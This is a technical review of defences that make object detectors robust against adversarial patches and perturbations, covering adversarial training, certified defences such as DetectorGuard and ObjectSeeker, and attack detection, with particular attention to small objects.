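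A detector trained only on square patches scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than one without a defence. Adding the faint whole-image perturbation raised the score to 72.8, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. Doubling the width of the training patches in a version with 16 squares lowered AP50 against AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

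The results also varied between detectors. FCOS scored 53.9 against AdvPatch without a defence but only 29.9 after whole-image training, so robustness to faint perturbations came with greater vulnerability to a patch. PBCAT raised the score to 58.0. With PBCAT, DN-DETR scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean photographs of people by only 0.8 points. This probably understates the general loss, because people in these photographs are easy to find and the undefended detector scores 96.2. On COCO, Li, Zhu and colleagues report only scores under attack. With a patch on every object, AP50 over all classes was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 with the whole-image recipe and 37.8 with PBCAT.

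These scores combine objects of all sizes, and the method may suit small objects less well. COCO images are often 640×480 pixels, and the training enlarges them until the shorter side measures 800. A 16×16 object then receives a patch about 11 pixels wide, so each of the 64 squares is little more than one pixel across. In person-detection tests, choosing single pixels instead of squares lowered AP50 from 77.6 to 67.4 against AdvPatch and from 60.2 to 20.4 against AdvTexture, though it helped slightly against AdvCaT. The same may happen with small objects, and a breakdown of the scores by size could test this.

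After a developer trains a detector to resist one patch, an attacker can compute a new patch against the improved detector. Patches produced by repeating this process are called higher-order patches. Research published in January 2026 found that even repeated rounds of such training are not enough to protect a detector.

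## Training aimed at small objects and at the background

After general adversarial training, detectors still perform far worse on small objects than on large ones, and many of their remaining errors come from confusing objects and background. Li and colleagues therefore called for adversarial training designed for small objects, and for network components that better separate foreground from background. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research on attacks or defences specific to small objects, and wrote that such defences were particularly needed.

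Little seems to have appeared since. A limited search of preprints in late 2026, covering small-object, size-aware, aerial, infrared and drone detection, found no defence that weights its training loss by object size or adapts its perturbation budget to it. The search did not cover higher resolution, tiling or new feature pyramids, so tested defences of those kinds may exist. The closest tested methods are for tiny infrared targets and cars seen from the air. The search found no AP_S scores under attack for any of them, so the only scores available are still those from general adversarial training.

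### What size-aware training would have to change

The designs in this part are proposals, without test results under attack.

An attack used in training usually raises a loss summed over many candidate boxes. On a grid with one box of the object's own size every 8 pixels, an object of 128×128 pixels can have 61 candidates with an IoU of at least 0.5, while one of 16×16 pixels has at most two. The large object then has far more influence on the perturbation. Dividing each object's loss by its number of matching candidates, n_i, would even this out:

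L_size = Σ_i (1 / n_i) · Σ_k l_ik

Here l_ik is the loss of the k-th candidate matched to object i. Class-aware adversarial training (CWAT) balances classes in a similar way but does not account for object size.

Giving small objects extra weight when the detector itself learns is a different change, and it has a price. Take a group of candidate boxes that all look the same to the detector, and suppose that a share q of them holds a real object. If training multiplies the loss on real objects by w, the objectness score that minimises the average loss is

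ô = w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

With q = 0.3 and no extra weight, the score is 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 removes all these boxes. With w = 3, the score rises to 0.56 and they all pass. The detector then reports seven pieces of background for every three objects it gains, and it is no better at telling objects from background.

If the same weight applies to all small candidates of a class, the formula raises their scores but keeps their order, so AP_S might not change. A size-weighted method would have to raise both AP_S under attack and the number of small objects found at a fixed threshold. It could do both if the extra weight led the network to learn better features for small objects, an effect the formula leaves out.

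Training also has to choose which part of the loss to attack. The supplementary results of Li and colleagues include scores by object size for an attack on the box term. Their adversarially trained detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone lost the following percentages of their clean AP:

| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35 | 34 | 32 |
| FCOS | 15 | 10 | 11 |
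| DN-DETR | 34 | 25 | 16 |

Object size made little difference for Faster R-CNN, but DN-DETR lost more than twice as large a share of its performance on small objects as on large ones. The attack on the classification term reduced performance on small objects much more in all three detectors, by between 58% and 63%. Training for small objects should therefore probably concentrate on classification, though a detector like DN-DETR may also need training against attacks on its boxes.

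A size-dependent budget would let the training attack change small objects more, or less, than large ones. A weaker attack on small objects would be easier to learn from, because a strong one may destroy what little detail they have, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the weaker limit. A stronger attack could make the detector more robust but reduce its clean accuracy, and ordinary adversarial training already reduces clean accuracy on small objects by more than a third.

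Higher resolution gives a small object more cells in the feature maps. For example, doubling an image's width and height turns a 16×16-pixel object into a 32×32-pixel one. Enlarging the image doesn't weaken a perturbation already in it, though, because each changed pixel becomes four pixels changed by about the same amount. Faster R-CNN gained more than SSD in the tests by Li and colleagues, but this is only weak evidence that resolution helps, because the two detectors also differ in design.

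Tiling cuts the image into overlapping pieces and runs the detector on an enlarged copy of each. A patch cannot disturb the features of tiles that don't contain it, which should help against patches placed in an object's surroundings. But more tiles can also produce more false boxes. If the detector averages one false box per tile, nine tiles produce nine, before duplicates in the overlaps are removed. The detector may also mistake parts of an object cut by a tile's edge for separate objects.

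These changes to training can help only if part of the object remains visible or its surroundings suggest that it is there. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reports that 47.2% of the objects in COCO and 9.7% of those in VOC take up less than 1% of the image, so a patch of that size can cover many of them completely.

### Small targets in infrared images

Infrared search systems look for targets that may be tiny, dim and almost without shape or texture. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, trained a detector for such targets together with a second network that chooses how to damage its images:

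1. For each training image, the second network selects a kind of damage and a severity. The options include noise, blur, changes in contrast and image compression, at three levels of severity.
2. The detector processes the damaged image. The higher its loss, the larger the second network's reward.
3. The detector then learns from both clean and damaged images, with a weight λ that sets the balance between them.

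The second network learns by reinforcement, which makes choices with high rewards more likely. It is trained this way because its choices are separate options, such as "blur" and "noise", and gradients can't pass through them. As the detector improves, the second network has to find harder cases.

This has the same nested form as adversarial training, but the inner search covers only a short list of corruptions and cannot adjust each pixel to the detector's weaknesses. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to poor images, but a gradient attack could still defeat the detector.

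Liu and colleagues report that IoU, measured here on the target's pixels rather than on boxes, improved by 21.96% across corruptions and by 4.97% on a standard benchmark. The 4.97% is a relative gain over DNANet, the network they modified, from 64.3 to 67.5 on one dataset. In a comparison under nine kinds of corruption, their detector had the highest average IoU, at 43.3, just ahead of ISNet at 41.7. But its IoU fell 44.4% from its score on clean images, a larger drop than ISNet's 40.9%.

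On undamaged images, the two versions of the new detector had about twice the false alarms of DNANet on average and found hardly any more targets. Averaged over three datasets, DNANet found 94.5% of the targets with a false-alarm score of 9.7, while the new versions found 94.8% and 94.5% with scores of 20.2 and 19.0. Both marked the targets' pixels more accurately than DNANet, and on one of the datasets, one version had fewer false alarms.

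*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* presents KGAT, which uses the fact that brightness in an infrared image depends on heat. The brightness of cars and people varies with the weather and the time of day, but their order by brightness often stays the same. KGAT's developers tested it against PGD and patch attacks and against ordinary corruptions.

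For each image, KGAT calculates the average brightness of every annotated class and of the background, and ranks them. It compares this ranking with the one implied by the detector's predictions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation is hard to optimise directly, so KGAT uses it to adjust the weight of the detection loss. Brightness relations that are stable across the dataset count for more than those that often change.

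A faint perturbation cannot easily reverse such an order. If an attack may change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, it can change a region's average by at most 8, whatever the region's size. Two regions whose averages differ by more than 16 levels therefore keep their order. This protects the physical cue, but a detector may still respond to other features that the attack has changed.

On the FLIR-ADAS dataset, KGAT made DINO 9.0% more robust on average than the second-best method did. Its developers also report better clean accuracy, which is unusual for adversarial training. KGAT includes the background in its ranking, so it comes close to separating objects from their surroundings as Li and colleagues recommended. However, its weights depend on class relations rather than object size. A tiny target's average is also less reliable under random noise because it is calculated from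 fewer pixels.

Meta Adversarial Training, a defence against patches, has also been tested on small objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists its best score on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset as 47%. Without the score of an undefended detector under the same attack, this figure doesn't show how much the training helped.

### ARMOR: hiding the background during training

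Cars seen from the air are often small in the image, and a new camera site may have only a few hundred labelled pictures. *ARMOR*, from August 2026, presents a training method for this situation. It defends against printed patches that an attacker places on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector. The method needs only the boxes that annotators have already drawn, and it doesn't compute any attacks during training.

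1. It makes ten copies of each training image and applies a random weather effect to each, such as snow, rain, fog or a change in brightness. Some copies stay unchanged.
2. It places a patch of random pixels in the middle of every annotated car, with a new pattern in each pass through the data, and fine-tunes the detector on these images.
3. It turns everything outside the annotated boxes black and continues the fine-tuning, so the detector has to recognise cars without their surroundings.
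4. It adds images with their original backgrounds to the masked ones and fine-tunes the detector on this hybrid set.

If masking blacks out everything except regions with cars, the detector can learn to report anything visible. It would then produce many false boxes in ordinary images, where everything is visible. The last stage is meant to prevent this. Its hybrid set includes visible background without cars, and training penalises boxes there.

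The developers added the components one at a time to a YOLOv3 detector. They measured confidence as the average objectness score on all the real cars, from 0 to 1. The attacked images carried a roof patch computed on the trained detector itself:

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.11 | 98 | 27 |
| With weather effects | 0.96 | 0.14 | 100 | 95 |
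| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 100 | 92 |
| The same, then masked images | 0.81 | 0.59 | 64 | 30 |
| Masked stage left out, hybrid stage kept | 0.94 | 0.49 | 100 | 86 |
| All stages | 0.92 | 0.62 | 100 | 97 |

Masking raised the confidence on attacked cars from 0.25 to 0.59, but AP fell from 92 to 30 on attacked images and from 100 to 64 on clean ones. The developers found many false positives among the predictions. The hybrid stage restored AP and kept the gain in confidence.

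The second row shows that AP can be high even when a detector misses most objects. With weather effects alone, AP under attack was 95, although the average confidence on the cars was only 0.14. AP stayed high because the cars still ranked above nearly everything else. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, the detector would have missed almost all of them. A developer who checked only AP would have considered the problem solved without adding any patches.

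Confidence alone would be just as misleading. After the masked stage, average confidence was above the threshold, but many boxes on empty ground also scored above it. Both measures have to improve, and in this table only the full method improved both.

Adding the masked stage to the others raised confidence from 0.49 to 0.62 when the attacker knew the defence, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 when the patch was computed on the original, undefended detector.

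#### How well the defence holds up

Fine-tuning with weather effects, and several defences added to it, reached confidences of only 0.14 to 0.30 against patches computed with knowledge of the fine-tuned detector. *ARMOR* reports that adversarial training by fine-tuning was unstable and did badly in every setting, but gives no scores for it.

An average confidence of 0.62 still leaves some cars undetected. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 across cars, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27% would be below 0.5. This estimate is rough, because objectness scores are limited to between 0 and 1 and may be distributed quite differently.

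Stronger attacks also lowered the average. The developers changed one part of the original attack at a time:

| Change to the attack | Average confidence on attacked cars |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.62 |
| Different optimiser | 0.66 |
| Computed on ordinary images instead of hybrid ones | 0.57 |
| Minimises the final score instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Minimises the average score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
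| Starts from a random pattern | 0.48 |

The most effective change was to start the attack from a random patch instead of one that already worked against the undefended detector. This lowered the average score against ARMOR to 0.48, which is below the usual detection threshold but higher than the other defences scored under the original attack. The developers didn't report combining the successful changes, so an attacker might be able to push the score lower.

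A physical test on the same street used a printed patch, computed on the undefended detector and stuck on a car roof. The detector's average confidence was 0.01 without a defence, 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR.

The paper attributes the method's success to the network relying on only the few features that matter for recognising a car, which would leave an attacker fewer directions to exploit. One measure, the effective number of dimensions in the network's features, fell from 1.74 to 1.64, but the values vary by more than 0.5 in either direction, so the drop is weak support for this explanation. The ablation is better evidence that masking matters.

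#### One class and two small datasets

The main experiment used 843 images from one video feed of a street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. A second experiment used 541 drone images of a car park. In that experiment, ARMOR reached a confidence of 0.71 under attack, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both datasets contain only one class, cars, and the results have no breakdown by object size. The results show that the method can work for cars seen from above, some of which may be small, but not that it makes detection of small objects in general more robust.

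Adversarial training could work less well on classes and patches that it did not include. *AdROD* (2026), a work on driving scenes, tested adversarially trained detectors on attacked stop signs. One had trained on stop signs with a different type of patch. Another had trained on attacked people, so both the object and the patch differed from those in the test, and it did noticeably worse. ARMOR's random patterns may generalise better than patches optimised for one class, but this needs testing on several classes.

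### Training a detector to ignore its surroundings

ARMOR's masked stage takes an extreme approach to limiting a detector's reliance on context. Saha and colleagues had already proposed training with this aim in 2019, to defend against their own context patches. If a detector's score for a car depends less on the surrounding road, a pattern on the road should do less damage.

ARMOR's developers tested this with patches placed on the ground around the cars. Average confidence was 0.78 with ARMOR and between 0.21 and 0.66 with the other defences. The patches came from an earlier attack on an undefended detector. The developers did not make new ones against ARMOR because that would have taken over 600 times as much computation as making a roof patch. The result therefore supports the idea only for patches transferred from another detector.

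Small objects contain little detail, however, so a detector may need their surroundings to recognise them. ARMOR's developers drove palm-sized toy cars past the camera to create motion blur, which also removes detail. On unattacked images, the detector's confidence was 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.65 after ARMOR. The developers suspect that ARMOR had made the detector rely heavily on the appearance of sharp cars. With a patch, confidence was 0.23 after fine-tuning and 0.59 after ARMOR. Because small objects lack detail much as blurred ones do, limiting context could reduce accuracy more for them than for large objects, but this is a conjecture.

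Masking may also make the detector more likely to learn the shortcut. In a 640×480 image with one object of 16×16 pixels, masking leaves less than 0.1% of the image visible. The detector can find the only visible spot in a black image without learning what the object looks like. For small objects, the hybrid stage may therefore need more images with ordinary backgrounds, or masked images that also leave object-sized patches of background visible.

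### Training on false positives made for the purpose

The hybrid stage uses ordinary backgrounds to reduce false boxes. Another approach is to generate backgrounds that a detector is likely to mistake for objects and label them as background in training. In 2025, researchers used this to detect polyps, or growths, in images of the bowel, and improved accuracy on ordinary images.

Such examples can help because the detector learns almost nothing from most background, which is easy to classify. A smooth patch of tissue gets a score near zero, while a fold that looks like a polyp produces a large loss, which pushes the network to learn a feature that distinguishes folds from polyps.

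If the network can't find a feature that separates real objects from artificial backgrounds made to look like them, training on those backgrounds leads to misses. Suppose that ten boxes look alike to the detector and seven of them hold real objects. The best score for these boxes is 0.7, the fraction that hold objects, and with a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports all ten. Adding seven artificial backgrounds that look the same lowers the best score to 7/17, or 0.41. The detector then drops all ten boxes, including the seven that hold real objects. Small objects are at particular risk because they have less detail to distinguish them from an imitation.

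Better accuracy on ordinary images does not show that a detector is robust to attack. Training uses a fixed collection of artificial false positives, but an attacker can search for a new perturbation after training is finished. A fabrication attack may still be able to raise the score of some background regions, and a vanishing attack may push a real object below the threshold more easily if training has already lowered its score. To test the approach as a defence, researchers would have to compute both attacks on the trained detector and count missed objects and false boxes at the same confidence threshold.

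## Alarms, masking and guarantees against hidden objects

Training can make a detector harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can cause a stated failure. Three early certified defences for object detectors leave the trained detector unchanged and add steps around it. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker protect against patches that hide objects, while median smoothing limits how far a faint perturbation of the whole image can move the boxes.

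### DetectorGuard: an alarm for objects without a box

*DetectorGuard* describes a system that runs a second network beside an ordinary detector. The system raises an alarm if this network finds signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box, so an attacker has to fool both to hide an object.

The second network is an image classifier designed so that a patch can reach only a few of its features. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each feature depends on a square of up to 483×483 pixels, so one patch can disturb most of them. The classifier in DetectorGuard, BagNet-33, limits this square to 33×33 pixels. Neighbouring squares are 8 pixels apart, so the number of features that a patch of width p can reach in each direction is at most

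(p + 33 − 1) / 8, rounded up.

For a 32×32-pixel patch, this gives 8 features in each direction, so the patch can affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features that BagNet computes for a 416×416-pixel image.

The system processes each image in six steps:

1. The ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, produces its boxes.
2. BagNet calculates how strongly each small square supports each class, and the system sets all negative values to zero. A patch can then remove evidence for an object but cannot add evidence against it.
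3. A window of 8×8 features slides across the image. At each position, the classifier combines the evidence in the window into a score for each class, and the system adds these scores to every point in the window.
4. At each point, the system keeps only the highest score for any object class and discards the class name. Points above a threshold become 1 and all others 0, which gives an objectness map.
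5. The system erases the parts of the map that lie inside the detector's boxes.
6. If the remaining points form a dense cluster, the system raises an alarm and outputs no boxes. Otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes unchanged.

#### Why the classifier can afford to miss objects

The restricted view makes the classifier inaccurate. According to *DetectorGuard*, even the best patch-resistant classifier of the time lost more than 20% of its accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Most of the classifier's errors are harmless in this system, however. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike has no effect, because step 4 discards the class names. If the classifier misses an object that the detector finds, the map is empty inside the detector's box and the system outputs the box.

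On clean images, the harmful error is a cluster of objectness on empty background, because it causes a false alarm. The developers therefore tuned the classifier to report few false objects, even though this made it miss many real ones.

This kept the loss of accuracy on clean images small. YOLOv4's AP50 fell from 73.6 to 73.4 on COCO and from 93.1 to 92.4 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. The system raised false alarms on 1.6% of the COCO images and 1.7% of the KITTI images. At ten frames per second, a rate of 1.7% would mean a false alarm about every six seconds on average, although the alarms would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames are so similar.

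If the classifier doesn't recognise an object even in the clean image, the alarm won't go off when a patch hides that object from the detector.

#### The proof and its limits

To certify an object, the developers first check that the system detects it in the clean image. Then, for every possible patch position, they set to zero all the evidence the patch can reach. This is the worst an attacker can do, because step 2 excludes negative values. If, at every position, enough evidence remains to form a cluster inside the object's box, no patch of that size can hide the object without triggering the alarm. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computes the patch, so it also covers attackers who know the defence.

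Certified recall is the share of annotated objects for which this proof succeeds. With YOLOv4 and a 32×32 patch, it had the following values, in per cent:

| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| COCO | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| KITTI | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

On clean images, the detector found 60% of the COCO objects and 80% of the others at the confidence thresholds used. An object without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to hide, because the proof fails if even one patch position might work. But only 1.9% of COCO objects had a guarantee against patches placed on them, which is very little. The classifier is the main limit, so a better detector would hardly help. When the developers simulated one that finds every object in clean images, the certified share rose only to 2.2%.

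With the simulated detector on VOC, reducing the patch from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels also helped little, raising certified recall for patches on the object by only 2.8 percentage points. The smaller patch has a sixteenth of the area but can still affect 25 features, compared with 64 for the larger one, because each feature depends on an image region much larger than the 8×8 patch.

The certificate also guarantees less than a correct detection. An alarm counts as a success, and so does a box that covers only part of the object or has the wrong class. Step 5 doesn't limit the size of a box, so one false box spanning a whole street would erase all the objectness inside it and prevent an alarm. The certificate would still hold, because the false box also covers the hidden pedestrian.

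An attacker might also trigger alarms deliberately with a patch that imitates an object, because the system limits how far a patch can lower the evidence for an object but not how far it can raise that evidence. The system would then output no boxes. The developers suggest that a self-driving car could hand control back to the driver after an alarm, which may be reasonable if alarms are rare but not if they are frequent.

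For attacks that create false objects, the developers propose another classifier that checks each box and deletes those it recognises as background. They offer no proof for this extension.

### ObjectSeeker: detection with half the image masked

*ObjectSeeker*, a 2022 paper from the same research group, presents a defence that runs an ordinary detector on masked versions of the image, so that some versions no longer contain the patch. The defence does not need an alarm or a special classifier.

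The system divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. Each line splits the image into two parts, and the system masks first one part and then the other, which gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked images covers the patch completely. The same masks work for patches of many shapes and sizes, so the defender doesn't have to know what the patch looks like.

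The detector then finds the same object in many of these images, often only in part. IoU is a poor way to recognise such duplicates. If a mask hides the left half of a motorbike, the box around the right half has an IoU of only 0.5 with the full box, even though it lies completely inside it. ObjectSeeker therefore uses intersection over area:

IoA = area that both boxes share / area of the first box

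The half box has an IoA of 1 with the full box. The system also runs the detector on the unmasked image and keeps all the boxes it finds. It deletes a box from a masked image if its IoA with one of these boxes is above 0.6. It then merges overlapping boxes among those left and adds the results to the output.

On a clean image, the original boxes eliminate nearly all the extra ones. When a vanishing attack removes an object's original box, the extra boxes for that object remain, so it reappears in the output.

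#### What an attacker could still do

An attacker who knows the defence could create a false box in the unmasked image that is just large enough to delete the good box from a masked one. The proof takes this into account. Let m be the area of the good box, o the part of it that lies outside the object, and g the area of the object. To delete the good box, the false box has to cover more than 0.6 · m of it. Even if it covers all of o first, more than 0.6 · m − o must lie on the object. The output therefore always covers more than

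(0.6 · m − o) / g

of the object. For an object of 100×100 pixels and a good box of 50×100 pixels entirely inside it, this guarantees 30%. The main experiments, however, count an object as certified if the guaranteed share is anything above zero.

The developers compared both defences using YOLOR, a one-stage detector, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall, again in per cent, requires the correct class for ObjectSeeker but not for DetectorGuard.

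| Dataset and defence | Clean AP50 (undefended → defended) | Patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 94.3 → 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 70.3 → 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

On COCO, ObjectSeeker certified 15.5% of objects against a patch on the object, five times as many as DetectorGuard. That is still only about a quarter of the 60% that the defended detector found on clean images at the same setting. Against distant patches, ObjectSeeker certified more than two thirds as many objects as the detector found on clean images.

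Patch size mattered mainly when the patch lay on the object. On VOC, enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall for patches beside the object or far from it. Splitting the patch in two lowered certified recall more than enlarging it did. In a repeat of the test on 200 VOC images, with two patches of 0.5% each and two parts of the image masked at a time, certified recall was 51.7% for distant patches and 5.1% for patches on the object.

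A stricter version of ObjectSeeker guarantees a box with an IoU above 0.5. This guarantee held for about 50% of VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object.

#### False boxes and computing time

ObjectSeeker's certificate covers only hidden objects, and its design may make false objects easier to create. A false box that appears in just one of the 120 masked images reaches the output unless a box from the original image eliminates it. To limit such errors, the system accepts boxes from masked images only if their confidence is at least 0.7 for YOLOR on COCO and 0.8 on VOC. Lowering this threshold would certify more objects but also let in more false boxes on clean images. The high threshold probably makes small objects harder to certify, because detectors may give them lower confidence even when nothing is masked.

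The system also has to run the detector 121 times per image. Eight graphics processors made this 6.6 times as fast, and the developers optimised it further to process a VOC image in 40 milliseconds. DetectorGuard gave better protection with less than 20 times the computation of an ordinary detector.

### When the patch is as large as the object

A 32×32 patch covers only 0.6% of a 416×416-pixel image, but it takes up more of the image than nearly half the objects in COCO, 44.6% of those in KITTI and 15.2% of those in VOC. For a 64×64 patch, *DetectorGuard* gives shares of more than 66.3% for COCO, 75.9% for KITTI and 36.5% for VOC. A square patch could completely cover many of these objects, though some are long and thin and would partly stick out.

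No defence can recover a completely covered object from a single image. If a patch covers every pixel of a pedestrian, the image is identical to one where the same patch covers an empty piece of road, so a detector has to give the same output for both. It either misses the pedestrian in the first scene or falsely detects one in the second. A shadow or a bicycle beside the patch may make a pedestrian more likely, but cannot confirm that one is there. An alarm that recognises the patch would go off in both scenes. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as an earlier video frame or the view from a second camera.

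Both papers assume that part of the object stays visible, but their tests also count small objects that the patch can cover completely. Some of the missing certified recall is therefore impossible to achieve. The DetectorGuard paper gives the many small objects as a reason for its low figures, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the system certified only 10.1% of COCO objects against distant patches, which don't cover the object at all.

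ObjectSeeker can fail when a patch is beside a small object, because its lines may be too far apart to separate the two. In an image 640 pixels wide, the vertical lines are about 21 pixels apart, so an object 16 pixels wide can lie between two neighbouring lines together with the edge of a patch. Masking one side of a vertical line to remove the patch then also removes the object, and the defence fails unless a horizontal line separates them. An object 128 pixels wide crosses about six lines, so a mask can remove a patch beside it and leave most of the object visible.

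Large objects have a similar problem when the patch lies on them. A square patch covering 1% of a 640×480 image is about 55 pixels wide. At the centre of a 128×128 object, it leaves a strip of about 36 pixels on each side. The mask has to end at one of the lines, which can cut off up to 21 more pixels, so the detector may have to recognise the object from a strip only 15 to 36 pixels wide. Adding more lines would make the cut more precise, but on VOC the developers found little gain beyond 30.

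Certified recall depends heavily on object size. In *DetectorGuard*'s tests on the 20 VOC classes, it was higher for classes with larger objects. For dogs it reached about 60% with a patch close by, compared with about 20% over all classes. The developers argue that missing a large object nearby is more serious than missing a small one far away. This argument is less convincing for a fast car, which has to start braking while a pedestrian still looks small.

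#### Removing the patch from the image

Some defences try to find and remove the patch before the detector processes the image. SAC trains a network to mark patch pixels, Jedi looks for areas with unusually disordered pixel values, and PAD looks for areas that have little in common with their surroundings.

A small real object can have the same properties. A distant traffic sign, for example, is a compact, colourful area that contrasts with the trees behind it. If the defence mistakes the sign for a patch and removes it, the detector misses the sign even though nobody has attacked the image. ObjectSeeker avoids this error because it keeps every box from the unmasked image and uses the masked images only to add boxes.

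Patch removal can still help when the patch covers part of a large object, since the detector may recognise the rest. But it can also remove small objects from clean images, and researchers would have to count these separately because an average over all object sizes can hide the loss. An attacker may also be able to design a patch that the defence doesn't recognise. *ObjectSeeker* warns that stronger attacks adapted to a defence may defeat methods that have no proof of robustness.

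### Median smoothing for faint perturbations

Masking doesn't help against a perturbation that covers the whole image. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, addressed this case with what they describe as the first certified defence for object detectors. It works with an existing detector and needs no new training:

1. It makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of σ.
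2. It removes most of the noise from each copy with a denoising network and runs the detector.
3. It arranges the boxes from all the copies so that those for the same object have the same place in the list.
4. For each edge of a box, it outputs the median position over all the copies.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values. If the left edge of a car is at pixel 100 in nine copies and at pixel 400 in the tenth, the mean is 130 but the median is 100. The guarantee for a mean also depends on the largest and smallest values the detector could output, which makes it too loose to be useful for box positions.

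The proof limits how far an attack can move the median. Let ε be the greatest permitted Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Under any such attack, the median stays between two percentiles of the positions in the noisy copies of the original image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, the two limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If these are at pixels 98 and 103 for the left edge of the car, no permitted perturbation can move the median edge outside this range. The system estimates the percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

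Chiang and colleagues combine the two limits for each of the four edges into 16 possible boxes and take the one with the lowest IoU with the annotated object. If its IoU is high enough and the class label cannot change, the detection is certified. This guarantee is much stronger than those for patches because it covers the box's position, size and class.

#### Objects that disappear in the noise

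The number of boxes varies from copy to copy, and when a copy has too few, Chiang and colleagues fill the empty places in the list with infinity. If ε equals σ and the detector misses an object in more than about 16% of the copies, the upper limit can become infinite and the object gets no certificate. Random noise plausibly hides small objects more easily, which would make them the hardest to certify, but this still needs testing.

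A missing box can also shift the boxes after it to the wrong places in the list. To limit this, Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class or by position in a 3×3 grid. A dog that the detector finds in only some of the copies then doesn't weaken the certificate for a car.

The permitted perturbation is very small. The example images in the paper use a length of 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 640×480 colour image, each value changes by only about a tenth of a brightness level. The COCO attacks by Li and colleagues can change each value by up to 4/255. Changing every value by that much gives a length of about 15, roughly 40 times as large. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks of that strength, or ordinary patches, whose pixels can take any value.

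The method also loses more accuracy on clean images than the defences against patches do. *DetectorGuard* reports that the method's AP on COCO falls by more than 10%, compared with less than 1% for DetectorGuard itself. The two protect against different attacks, so these figures compare only their losses on clean images.

### Which errors give an attack away

DetectorGuard raises its alarm by comparing two networks. Looking for contradictions within a single detector's output takes less computation. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested this on different kinds of attack in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*. The method offers no guarantee, and they found that vanishing attacks are the hardest to notice.

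A detector normally has one output for each class. Görnhardt and colleagues instead give each class a codeword, a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and train the network to predict each digit separately. They use Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their digits. For four classes, the codewords could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

A prediction of 1010 matches the second class exactly. If an attack changes the third digit, the prediction becomes 1000, which would require class probabilities of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A probability cannot be negative, so the digits are inconsistent. The method finds the nearest valid probabilities, here 0 for the first class and 1/3 for each of the others, and uses the difference to measure the inconsistency.

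Uncertain predictions contain some contradictions even in clean images. A small additional network therefore learns how much contradiction is normal at each confidence level, and the method flags an image if its level of contradiction is too far from normal. Training requires only clean images. The new codewords slightly lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN on clean VOC images, from 41.0 to 40.4.

#### Results for three kinds of attack

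The tests used the TOG attacks on Faster R-CNN, at strengths from 0.25 to 16 brightness levels. The next table gives the probability, in per cent, that an attacked image receives a higher score than a clean one. A value of 50 is no better than chance. BDD100K is a dataset of driving scenes.

| Attack | VOC, all strengths | VOC, strongest | BDD100K, all strengths | BDD100K, strongest | COCO, all strengths |
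|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 94.7 | 100 | 83.0 | 98.8 | 75.1 |
| Mislabelling | 93.8 | 100 | 75.4 | 97.4 | 72.6 |
| Vanishing | 70.6 | 76.4 | 57.1 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

On VOC, fabrication and mislabelling attacks became easy to recognise as they grew stronger. But the score for vanishing attacks rose to 79.9 at a strength of 4, then fell to 76.4 at a strength of 16. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a stronger vanishing attack makes the detector more confident that the objects are background. Background has its own codeword, so a confident prediction of background contains few contradictions.

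On BDD100K, however, vanishing attacks became easier to flag as they grew stronger, and the score rose from 51.1 to 69.6, so the decline on VOC is not a general rule. Vanishing was the hardest of the three attacks to recognise on every dataset, though only narrowly on COCO.

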